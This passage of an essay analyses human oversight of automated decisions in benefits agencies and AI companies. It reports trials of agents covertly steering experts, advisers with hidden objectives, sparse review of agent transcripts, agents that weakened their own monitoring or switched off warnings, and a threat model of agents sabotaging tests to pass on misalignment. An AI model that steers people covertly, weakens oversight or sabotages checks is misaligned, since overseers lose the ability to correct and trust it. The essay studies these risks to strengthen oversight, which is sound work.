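Checking a sample of cases can also serve accuracy but not accountability to each family. If an agency has officials study 5% of refusals closely instead of hurrying through all of them, they may be more likely to spot a flaw that affects thousands of families, but the families in the other 95% get no human judgment. The EDPS points out that sampling also comes after the decision, when the harm may already have happened, and that it can miss errors that affect a small group.

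Official texts don't always make clear why the overseer must be human. Article 14(2) of the AI Act says that human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. If that is the whole purpose, a sufficiently good second machine might achieve it. But the account of Article 14 that bases the duty on respect for human autonomy would rule out replacing the human overseer with a machine, however many mistakes the machine prevented.

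An organisation that wants to break the letter of an oversight rule is a poor judge of the rule's intent. The agency with the second machine saves its officials' salaries, so it has a motive to conclude that the rule was only about errors. The letter is also easier to check. An inspector can see in minutes whether an official approved a refusal, but establishing whether the official judged it can take years. The Dutch fine against Uber came four years after the last incident it covered, and the company is still contesting the fine.

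It should therefore be easier to use a rule's intent to add to its requirements than to set them aside. An organisation shouldn't escape liability by pointing to a signature given without thought. But an organisation that believes it can serve the rule's purpose better without the signature should ask for the rule to be changed before it acts, except in an emergency like the crashed recruitment software. Lawmakers could prevent some of these disputes by writing the reason into the rule. If the law said that an official must approve each refusal "so that a person can answer for it", no agency could argue that a second machine would do.

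## Whether people in the loop exercise judgment

Officials may approve whatever a machine proposes even if their agency's rule gives the reason for human approval and they have been trained and can refuse. The best-known argument that this usually happens is in Green's 2022 survey of 41 policies on government algorithms. Green sorted the policies into three groups. The first restricts solely automated decisions, as described earlier. The second stresses that officials remain free to reject an algorithm's recommendation. The third, and most demanding, calls for "meaningful" human involvement, as Washington State does when its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions.

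A ban on solely automated decisions may require only that an official takes part. The other policies work only if officials can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that officials can't do this reliably, and notes that policymakers rarely cite evidence to the contrary.

He also argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a third of the people a fraud score flags have done nothing wrong. A legislature would probably refuse to let that score stop payments by itself, but might allow it if an official has to confirm each one. If the officials confirm nearly all of them, the people flagged are hardly better off than if the score alone decided, and the agency now has permission to use the score. The vendor and the agency can also blame the officials when a payment is wrongly stopped.

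This second charge depends on the first, because an official who caught most of the errors would be a real safeguard. The algorithms Green discusses mostly give an official one score or recommendation per case. Agents also make many choices before they reach a result, and newer experiments have begun to test how people respond to those choices.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of experts working with an AI agent made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

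The 50 participants were professionals trained in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what. Each spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative that was deciding whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service for its members. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%. To estimate the gain, each analyst had to make four choices. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the two options for each choice, and *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026) gives the share of analysts who followed the agent.

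| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By how much they changed over time, or by their levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only, or all members | 81% |

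For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. It had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

Across the four choices, people sided with the agent 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which side the agent took, so they would have agreed with it about half the time if it had had no influence. The 86% figure means that about 86% chose a given option when the agent favoured it, compared with about 14% when the agent opposed it, a difference of 72 percentage points.

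Both options were defensible in every case, so an analyst who agreed with the agent all four times could have produced a sound report. The trial shows that the coin usually determined which defensible answer the expert gave, but it doesn't show that experts accept bad advice.

A judge who accepts a barrister's argument exercises judgment after hearing both sides. The analysts may also have accepted good arguments, but according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

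Public officials face similar choices. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claims in which it is debatable whether two people live as a couple, and officials working alone would refuse half. If an agent always leaned towards refusal and influenced officials as strongly as it influenced these analysts, they would refuse 860. An official would have approved each refusal, and an auditor might find none of them unreasonable, but 360 more families would lose benefits because of the agent.

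### How far the result reaches

The effect on the analysts' final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the agent's recommendation had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

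The recommendation may still have depended on the agent. An exploratory analysis correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue using only which side the agent had taken on the four earlier choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. By the time analysts reached the recommendation, their estimate was already above or below the board's threshold, so they had little left to decide. An official who reserves only the last step for herself may be in the same position.

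The result may not apply to ordinary use, mainly because the agent was instructed to take sides. An agent without those instructions might mention both options or give way sooner. But in a check that KIberblick describes, even an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts at different firms who use the same agent could therefore all reach the same answer and mistake this for independent agreement. The researchers raise this danger themselves, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

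The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting most of the data, but after 17 participants had started. These limitations could not easily produce a 72-point difference, but the difference might be larger or smaller for a judge or doctor working in a familiar field. IT之家 reports that neither experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect within the trial.

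### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to see their conversations with the agent. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

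It is easy to read too much into the 15% figure. Analysts were asked for their reasons, not who had suggested them, so those who left out the agent weren't necessarily denying its role. Still, an organisation would learn very little from such answers about whether its experts are thinking for themselves. Their confidence wouldn't help either. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 71 among analysts who always followed the agent and 73 among those who departed from it at least once, according to 新智元.

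This complicates the argument from accountability, which calls for a person who knew the facts and could have decided differently. The analysts met both conditions. An analyst could sincerely defend to a farmer the reasons for ending the cooperative's service, but if the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have defended the opposite reasons.

### Did the agent reduce mistakes?

In the same trial, 3 of the 50 analysts who used the agent made a serious error in method or code, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked without it. The agent's users were also faster, with a median time of 65 minutes against 90.

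This comparison was not randomised. The coin flips determined only which options the agent favoured, and 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen to work without an agent. They may have differed from the others in skill, effort or familiarity with modern tools. The gap between 6% and 55% is large enough that the agent probably prevented some errors, but we can't tell how many from 11 volunteers.

If it did, the agent improved the part of the work that has right answers but also took over much of the part that doesn't. That could satisfy someone who wants human review only to prevent errors, but not someone who wants a person to make the value judgments.

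### Advisers with a hidden aim

In the analysts' trial, the agent was honest and neither option was bad. In September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published an experiment in *PNAS* that tested what happens when the adviser works against the person it advises. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design.

The 233 participants considered everyday problems such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again. One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden objective of earning points: 100 for steering the user to a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and none for the best. A third had the same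 objective plus a set of established persuasion techniques.

The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that someone would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight. If 20% of people would have preferred one anyway, multiplying the odds by five raises that share to about 56%. The largest measured shifts were 38 percentage points in the financial problems and 20 in the emotional ones.

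In the financial problems, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called the two misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, though some volunteered that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. The persuasion techniques made no reliable difference, which suggests that screening an adviser's messages for manipulative language wouldn't remove the danger.

The participants were making hypothetical choices for themselves, and nobody had told them to check the adviser. A trained official with a duty to look for errors might do better. The advisers also had the participants' personality profiles, and a benefits agent wouldn't normally have one for the official supervising it. The experiment is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that people's satisfaction with an AI system is a poor indicator of whether it serves them.

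### Professionals checking machines

Some studies of professionals are more encouraging. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as possible scams and explains its verdicts to security analysts. Analysts with the agent improved the accuracy of their verdicts by 77% relative to a control group. Microsoft was testing its own product, but the comparison was randomised and each verdict was clearly right or wrong.

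However, the analysts may have improved their results without judging the agent's verdicts, because people can do better just by copying an agent that is more accurate than they are. To find out whether the analysts add anything, a company would have to compare their verdicts with the agent's and count how many of the agent's errors they corrected.

Expertise seems to help when there is an error to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but finished less. The study was small, and participants chose how much to delegate, but its results fit with the analysts' trial because experts can recognise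 an invalid solution but have no visible error to catch in a defensible choice.

Expertise doesn't always protect people from errors. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. It also describes a study in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the students admitted the influence and the agents largely denied it.

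### Why people stop judging

Reviewers can start to approve decisions without exercising judgment for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) bring together research on these causes in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs.

The mammogram readers may have shown automation bias if they passed over a suspicious patch because the computer hadn't marked it. Anchoring, a related tendency, can occur even when there is no contrary evidence to overlook. People who hear an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, as the estate agents did. In 77% of the decisions in the analysts' trial, the agent gave its position before the analyst had taken one.

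Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, as with the official who must approve 40 steps on every claim. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person approving an agent's steps is often also its user, with their own work to finish. Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and people don't easily switch to slow, careful thinking when a request mid-task needs it.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve individual actions less often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching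 and stepping in.

That interpretation is plausible, though more interruptions could also mean that more goes wrong when nobody approves the steps. The records don't include errors that users failed to notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about different ways agents fail, such as exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did. The users rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. These ratings are impressions, not measurements of what people catch, but if they are right, stepping in when something looks wrong will work least well for the most severe failures.

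Overseers can also lose their skills gradually. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the rare occasions when they must take over. An official who has read only an agent's summaries for five years may no longer recognise a forged payslip, even with plenty of time to examine it.

There is still little direct evidence on this question for AI agents. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 software developers, in which AI assistance lowered comprehension scores, except when developers used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. The trial measured how well people learn a skill, so it is more relevant to trainees than to experts whose skills may be declining. It suggests that a new official who starts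 out supervising an agent may never learn enough to supervise it well.

Penalties for working slowly affect even alert, skilled reviewers. Suppose an official must close 30 claims a day, about 16 minutes each, and phoning a family to check the agent's account takes an extra 25 minutes. If one claim in 25 contains an error that a call would reveal, making three calls a day gives her about a 12% chance of finding one that day. But the calls take 75 minutes, enough time for nearly five claims, so she misses her target every day. She may therefore decide not to call, even if she understands automation bias.

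Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk that weak review will make the next version of an agent harder to question. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training may reward such summaries. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this has happened.

### Judging first, and seeing both sides

Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the machine's answer is meant to reduce anchoring, and it leaves a record of every change of mind. But the analysts' trial suggests that an initial view is weak protection. In the 38 cases where analysts had stated a preference before the agent gave its view, they switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's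 objections to two parts of it in a single line.

These analysts happened to state a view but weren't required to commit to it formally, so this isn't a direct test of the remedy. Switching can also be good, since a doctor who gives way to a more accurate diagnostic system will save patients. The remedy's bigger drawback is that an official who works through every file before seeing the agent's recommendation saves no time by using an agent. An agency might do this for one file in twenty, mainly to find out how often the recommendation changes the result.

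According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that an agent give the best argument for each option, which would make it less one-sided, or ask for the user's view first. They didn't test either proposal. They could test the first by repeating the trial with half the analysts receiving both arguments and measuring how far the 72-point difference falls.

The improvement would probably be only partial, because the agent would still write both arguments and could make one stronger. A balanced presentation could also make a plainly wrong option look reasonable. In the benefits office, an official might read a well-written case for refusing a family that is clearly entitled to benefits.

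### Fewer requests

Approval fatigue is a reason to ask people less often. In Anthropic's records of agents that customers built on its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, by the model's own classification. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about 8 times in 1,000 actions. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together, which would help with steps that are harmless individually but harmful in combination.

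The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Experienced users of Claude Code chose something like it, but no one has randomly assigned reviewers to many or few requests and counted the dangerous actions they stopped. Fewer requests also won't help an official whose output target leaves no time to read the eight that remain. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny and giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. They also recommend regular work without AI to counter loss of skill. They cite research to support these proposals but don't test them, and they note that people may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

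### Planting errors to measure review

An organisation can plant errors, as the Dutch regulator suggests, and count how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss errors should take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

The count can also be used to estimate how many genuine errors officials missed. Suppose they catch 30 of 50 planted errors in a year, or 60%, and find 90 genuine errors over the same period. If genuine errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, those 90 are about 60% of a total of about 150, so about 60 families received a wrong decision that nobody noticed.

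A planted error that is too obvious, such as an income with three extra zeros, will make review look better than it is. The sample must also be large enough, because an official who catches 20 planted errors out of 20 could still be missing about one in seven. The agency must also count the correct outputs that reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It also needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors before they affect a real family.

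Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job. For example, an official who knows that planted errors always involve payslips may check only the payslips.

Planted errors can't reveal the kind of influence in the analysts' trial, since there was no error to catch. An agency could instead use the trial's method by showing each of 200 closed, debatable claims to several officials, with a recommendation to pay or refuse attached at random. If officials refuse 80% of the claims when the machine recommends refusal and 20% when it recommends payment, the recommendation is determining the outcome of most of them. No family would be affected, because the claims are closed.

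Tests like these would supply the evidence Green wants governments to produce before they adopt an algorithm. He would replace reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that any human review works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted, the agency should not use it, even with a human checking.

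This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency and makes it harder to use an official's signature to excuse a bad system. It serves accuracy and legitimacy better than it serves the other reasons for requiring a human decision. The public can approve a sentencing machine after examining years of test results, but it can't consider the individual cases of future defendants. If the rule exists for accountability or dignity, someone still has to judge each defendant's case, and the tests can show whether the people assigned to do that are doing it.

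## Decisions inside AI companies

A bad approval may be harder to undo at a company that develops AI than at a benefits agency, because the company's agents write code, prepare training data and run tests for the agents that will replace them. A benefits agency that finds its officials have been approving wrong refusals can reopen the claims and replace the software. If a manager at an AI company approves a training run without noticing that an agent has tampered with the data, the resulting model may help train the next one.

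In their November 2026 report for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, Pistillo and colleagues call the worst case a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent influences how the company trains a new model, making that model misaligned too. The agent also sabotages the tests that should reveal the problem. The company then uses the new model for its own research, where the model has the same opportunities and is better able to use them. Pistillo and colleagues present this as a risk and don't report that any company has been through a full cycle. But they note that standard tests have failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

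Britain's AI Security Institute uses simulations to test how models behave when they help with safety research inside an AI company. Misbehaviour in that role could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect, according to its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Anthropic, which develops AI models, describes a related danger in *When AI builds itself*. Misalignment that is rare today could compound as models build their successors, though Anthropic also allows that models might find safety methods people have missed.

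### How far the handover has gone

Agents now do most of the execution. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 and more than 90% by November. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. These figures measure activity, and a company can produce far more code without making equally fast progress.

People at Anthropic review very few of the transcripts that its AI agents produce. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and staff read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate that agents produce 50 to 100 million a week and that people read about one in every one to two million. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

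That tiny share doesn't show how many serious problems people miss. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, so the 50 are probably more worrying than the rest. A company could measure how many are missed by planting flaws and counting those that get past both the monitors and the people. But Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

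Review can also be slow even when monitoring works. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags at once, Anthropic's staff would need almost two years to read them at 50 a week, though the company would presumably assign more people.

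### What the 26% measures

The handover of decisions is harder to measure. Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September.

"Leads" here means that agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and correct the agents and approve the results. The figure doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing off decisions about deployment and safety, although the summary of the Apollo report interprets it that way. The body of the report acknowledges that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Anthropic also reported that Claude wasn't working fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured.

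The average share of tasks that agents lead can hide a line of research that they run almost alone. Suppose a company has 100 research projects with ten tasks each, and agents lead 260 of the 1,000 tasks. They might lead two or three tasks in every project, or every task in 26 projects. The second pattern is much closer to agents building their successors, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report any line of research in which agents lead every task.

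Agents are also taking over some decisions about research direction, such as which experiments to run. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

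Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgment with that of its researchers. At 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, its best model in April suggested a better one 64% of the time, according to another Claude model that could see how the session ended. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A company that always followed the model would therefore correct many mistakes but also replace many good choices with worse ones.

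An agent that sets research direction can do harm without authorizing anything. It might favour designs that are hard to monitor, or propose safety experiments that waste money. A company can limit this by capping the computing power an agent can use without approval. An agent that can launch its own training experiments may have much more influence over its successor than one that can only make existing code run faster.

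### Which decisions to reserve

The Apollo report suggests decisions that a company could reserve for people. It offers them as a starting point for a standard list that a government body might draw up:

- approving a costly training run or scaling up experiments;
- deploying a model, either inside the company or to the public;
- weakening the oversight of agents;
- shutting down agents or training runs;
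- choosing a version of a model as the basis for further development;
- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment because of a risk assessment;
- retiring or replacing models.

Public release is an obvious candidate for human oversight, since a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Internal deployment may also need oversight, even though no customer is involved, because it may give an agent access to the training and testing of the next model.

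Weakening oversight belongs on the list because it can keep people from noticing violations of the other rules. It is also the easiest of these decisions to make by accident. An agent may raise an alert threshold to reduce clutter and treat the change as routine maintenance, like the agent that switched off the archive's warning emails.

The case for requiring a human decision is weaker for shutdowns, because delays like the one at OpenAI become harder to shorten if only a person may stop an agent. A company could instead let software pause an agent immediately but require a person to restart it, much as California lets an insurer's software approve treatment but not refuse it. The pause would have to preserve the agent's work, because a misaligned agent might otherwise destroy safety research by pausing the agents doing it.

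Most of the report's reasons for reserving these decisions for people depend on the fact that companies cannot verify that their agents are aligned. If they could, the case for requiring a person would have to rest more on accountability and legitimacy. Those arguments also apply here, because a release can expose millions of people to a risk they never agreed to.

### What the companies have promised

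Senior people at AI companies make the largest decisions today. Pistillo and colleagues, citing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 and OpenAI's 2024 account of its safety practices, name responsible scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees among those who decide. But assigning a decision to an executive today is a weaker commitment than promising never to give it to an agent. Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which decisions the leading companies would reserve for humans no matter how capable their agents became.

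Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but did not say which. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that people would continue to oversee AI that helps to improve itself (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). This assurance is general enough that a company could honour it while letting agents approve training runs under supervision.

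The companies have been more specific about giving outsiders access. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that companies signing a White House accord had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. An evaluator with this access could discover that an agent had made a decision meant for a person, but the pledge doesn't specify which decisions those are.

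Outside scrutiny matters because human decision-makers can also misjudge how far their agents have advanced. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

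### Three disclosures

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people, how they ensure that those people exercise judgment, and any reserved decisions that an agent made anyway. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, would write the reporting standard. Companies could report to the government confidentially or in the safety documents that state laws already require, and independent examiners would check the reports.

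Examiners could hold a company to its list of reserved decisions. The list would need precise thresholds, because a company that reserved only "large" training runs could divide one into several smaller ones.

A company could show that its human reviewers exercise judgment by planting deliberately flawed proposals and reporting the share they reject. One such proposal might be to release a model whose test results don't support the release. American airport security already tests its officers this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens.

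This test is harder to run on rare decisions than on benefit claims or luggage. If a company plants four flawed proposals a year and its executives reject three, the score is 75%, but one different answer would make it 50% or 100%. Executives who suspect a test may also check proposals more carefully than usual. As the analysts' trial suggests, an agent can also steer people towards one defensible option over another without proposing anything they would recognise as flawed.

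The requirement to disclose violations would cover incidents like those at OpenAI in which agents weakened their own monitoring. If OpenAI had reserved such changes for people, it would have had to report each case. A company may have nothing to report because its agents behave well or because it detects violations poorly, so examiners would need to know how many planted flaws its monitors and reviewers miss.

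Voluntary access has not always produced public evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety dropped out of the assessment partway through. That check should have been among the more practical ones, because Anthropic itself calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

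Secrecy is a weaker objection to the disclosures about authorization. A rival would learn little about training a better model from knowing that people must approve each release, or that executives rejected three of four bad proposals. Apollo Research could gain from a rule requiring outside examiners, since it has already tested monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI. But the main figures in its report come from the AI companies.

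### The cost of waiting for people

Developers have a reason to delegate more decisions to AI, because it seems to be speeding up their research. Faisal's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu, in an interview with the *Financial Times* published on 29 November, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities. The article adds that he did not claim that the process runs by itself.

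METR estimated that models at Anthropic were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of this was due to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

As agents get faster, human review takes up a larger share of a project's time. If a project needs 90 days of agent work and 10 days of human review, removing the review saves a tenth of the time. If agents become ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and removing the review cuts it to nine, which more than doubles the speed. Engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. A company that keeps the review may fall behind one that drops it, and Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer alone would mainly change who leads.

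This argument is stronger against having people check every code change than against reserving the largest decisions for people. Faisal reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Even at that pace, about 12 days apart on average, an executive could spend two days on each release while other work continued. A rule that bound every developer would also reduce the competitive disadvantage, but only if governments could enforce it on foreign rivals too.

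Another argument for the handover is that AI reviewers can read far more than people can. Reading 50 million transcripts a week at a minute each would take about 21,000 people working full time. Looking back at past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic also found that having Claude review every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. But those bugs were accidental, and an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it checks or even collude with it.

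AI companies have too many transcripts to review without AI, but an executive can use AI reviewers to search millions of records and still decide herself whether to authorize the next training run. She would need some evidence not selected by the AI reviewers, such as an outside evaluator's findings or the results of a test that her own staff designed and ran.

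## How to decide which decisions a human must make

Executives at an AI company can authorise each major release themselves, but a benefits agency makes thousands of decisions a month, and most of them don't need a person. Suppose an agency's autonomous agent handles 10,000 cases a month, and two officials have a combined 260 hours a month for review. If they looked at every case, they would have about 94 seconds for each.

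The agency can work out where to spend those hours by asking six questions in order:

1. What exactly does the machine decide?
2. Which reason, if any, rules out full delegation?
3. Can someone undo the effect in time?
4. Can a person judge the case well?
5. Are there enough people to do it?
6. If not, should the agency use the machine here at all?

Staffing comes late in the list because an agency that started with it might find that its staff can spare 94 seconds a case and call that human review without asking what the review is for.

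### What the agent decides, and why a person might be needed

The agency should group the agent's decisions by their effect on a family, regardless of their labels in the software. In this invented example, 8,200 of the 10,000 cases end in an award or renewal under fixed criteria. Another 1,400 end in a minor refusal, such as refusing a £40 school uniform grant because the family's income is over a fixed limit. In the remaining 400, a family would lose a benefit it lives on. These include claims that the agent would close because a document is missing.

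The agency writes down, next to each kind of decision, why a person might have to make it. For the 400 grave cases, accountability and dignity both apply, however good the agent is. A £40 refusal isn't grave enough for either, so the only reason to check it is that the agent may be wrong. That is also the only reason to check awards, where a mistake can leave a family owing money months later.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues instead that people must keep the authority to set and revise the purposes and standards an agent works to, but can delegate execution, verification and routine decisions. An agency that followed this view could write the criteria for refusals, keep the power to change them, and let the agent refuse all 400 families. This would help protect against an agent that drifts from the agency's aims. But no person would have considered the individual cases, even though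 a refusal that is routine for the agency may be the most important decision made about that family all year.

### Whether someone can undo the effect in time

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, an official's approval doesn't make a stopped payment any easier to restore. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes limits on automation in software security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost".

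The agency can sometimes make a decision more reversible. If it stops a family's payments immediately and takes six weeks to hear an appeal, the family may miss its rent before anyone reads the file. If it keeps paying until the appeal is over, a wrong decision does much less damage. Continuing payments helps only families who already receive the benefit and appeal. It also leaves the accountability problem partly unsolved, because no official judges the cases of families who don't appeal.

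Minor refusals need a different safeguard, because the harm comes from their number. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. The agent keeps a running total of the irreversible effects of its actions and must stop for human authorisation when the total reaches a limit. A benefits agency could adapt this by making its agent stop after 2,000 minor refusals in a month, 600 more than usual. If a faulty update made the agent reject every application for a uniform grant, the agent would stop at the limit instead of continuing until someone noticed.

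### Whether a person would improve the decision

Human review can prevent mistakes, but it also costs money and introduces mistakes of its own. The net value of reviewing one case is

*e·c·L − (1 − e)·w·L − k*

where *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, *w* is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn, *L* is the loss from a wrong decision and *k* is the cost of the review. The first term is the loss that review prevents, and the second is the loss it causes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads financial documents, using the error rate that remains after review.

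For the 400 grave cases, suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions, and a wrong decision does £20,000 of harm. Suppose also that each review takes half an hour of an official's time, which costs £30. If reviewers catch 40% of the agent's errors, review prevents £160 of expected harm per case but adds £196 through wrongly overturned decisions, so after the £30 for staff time there is a net loss of £66. If they catch 70%, review prevents £280 and there is a net gain of £54. Review breaks even if they catch 56.5%.

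The agent gets 392 of the 400 decisions right and 8 wrong, so reviewers have many more chances to spoil a good decision than to fix a bad one. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors correct about three and introduce about four new ones, which is why the result at 40% is negative.

A simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows the same effect. An environmental AI system was 92.7% accurate on its own. When it passed difficult cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. With a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, it rose to 93.6%. The system selected cases on the assumption that the reviewer never made mistakes, an assumption also used in many evaluations of such systems.

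An agency therefore has to measure both *c* and *w*, by planting errors and counting the correct decisions that reviewers reject. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also suggests having reviewers predict what an action will affect and how to reverse it before they see the answer. An official who can't name the payments that a closure would stop doesn't know enough to approve it.

Under the formula, human review of the uniform grants isn't worth its cost. If the agent is wrong in 1% of these cases and an error costs a family £40, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 40 pence of expected loss per case, at a cost of £30.

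### What the formula leaves out

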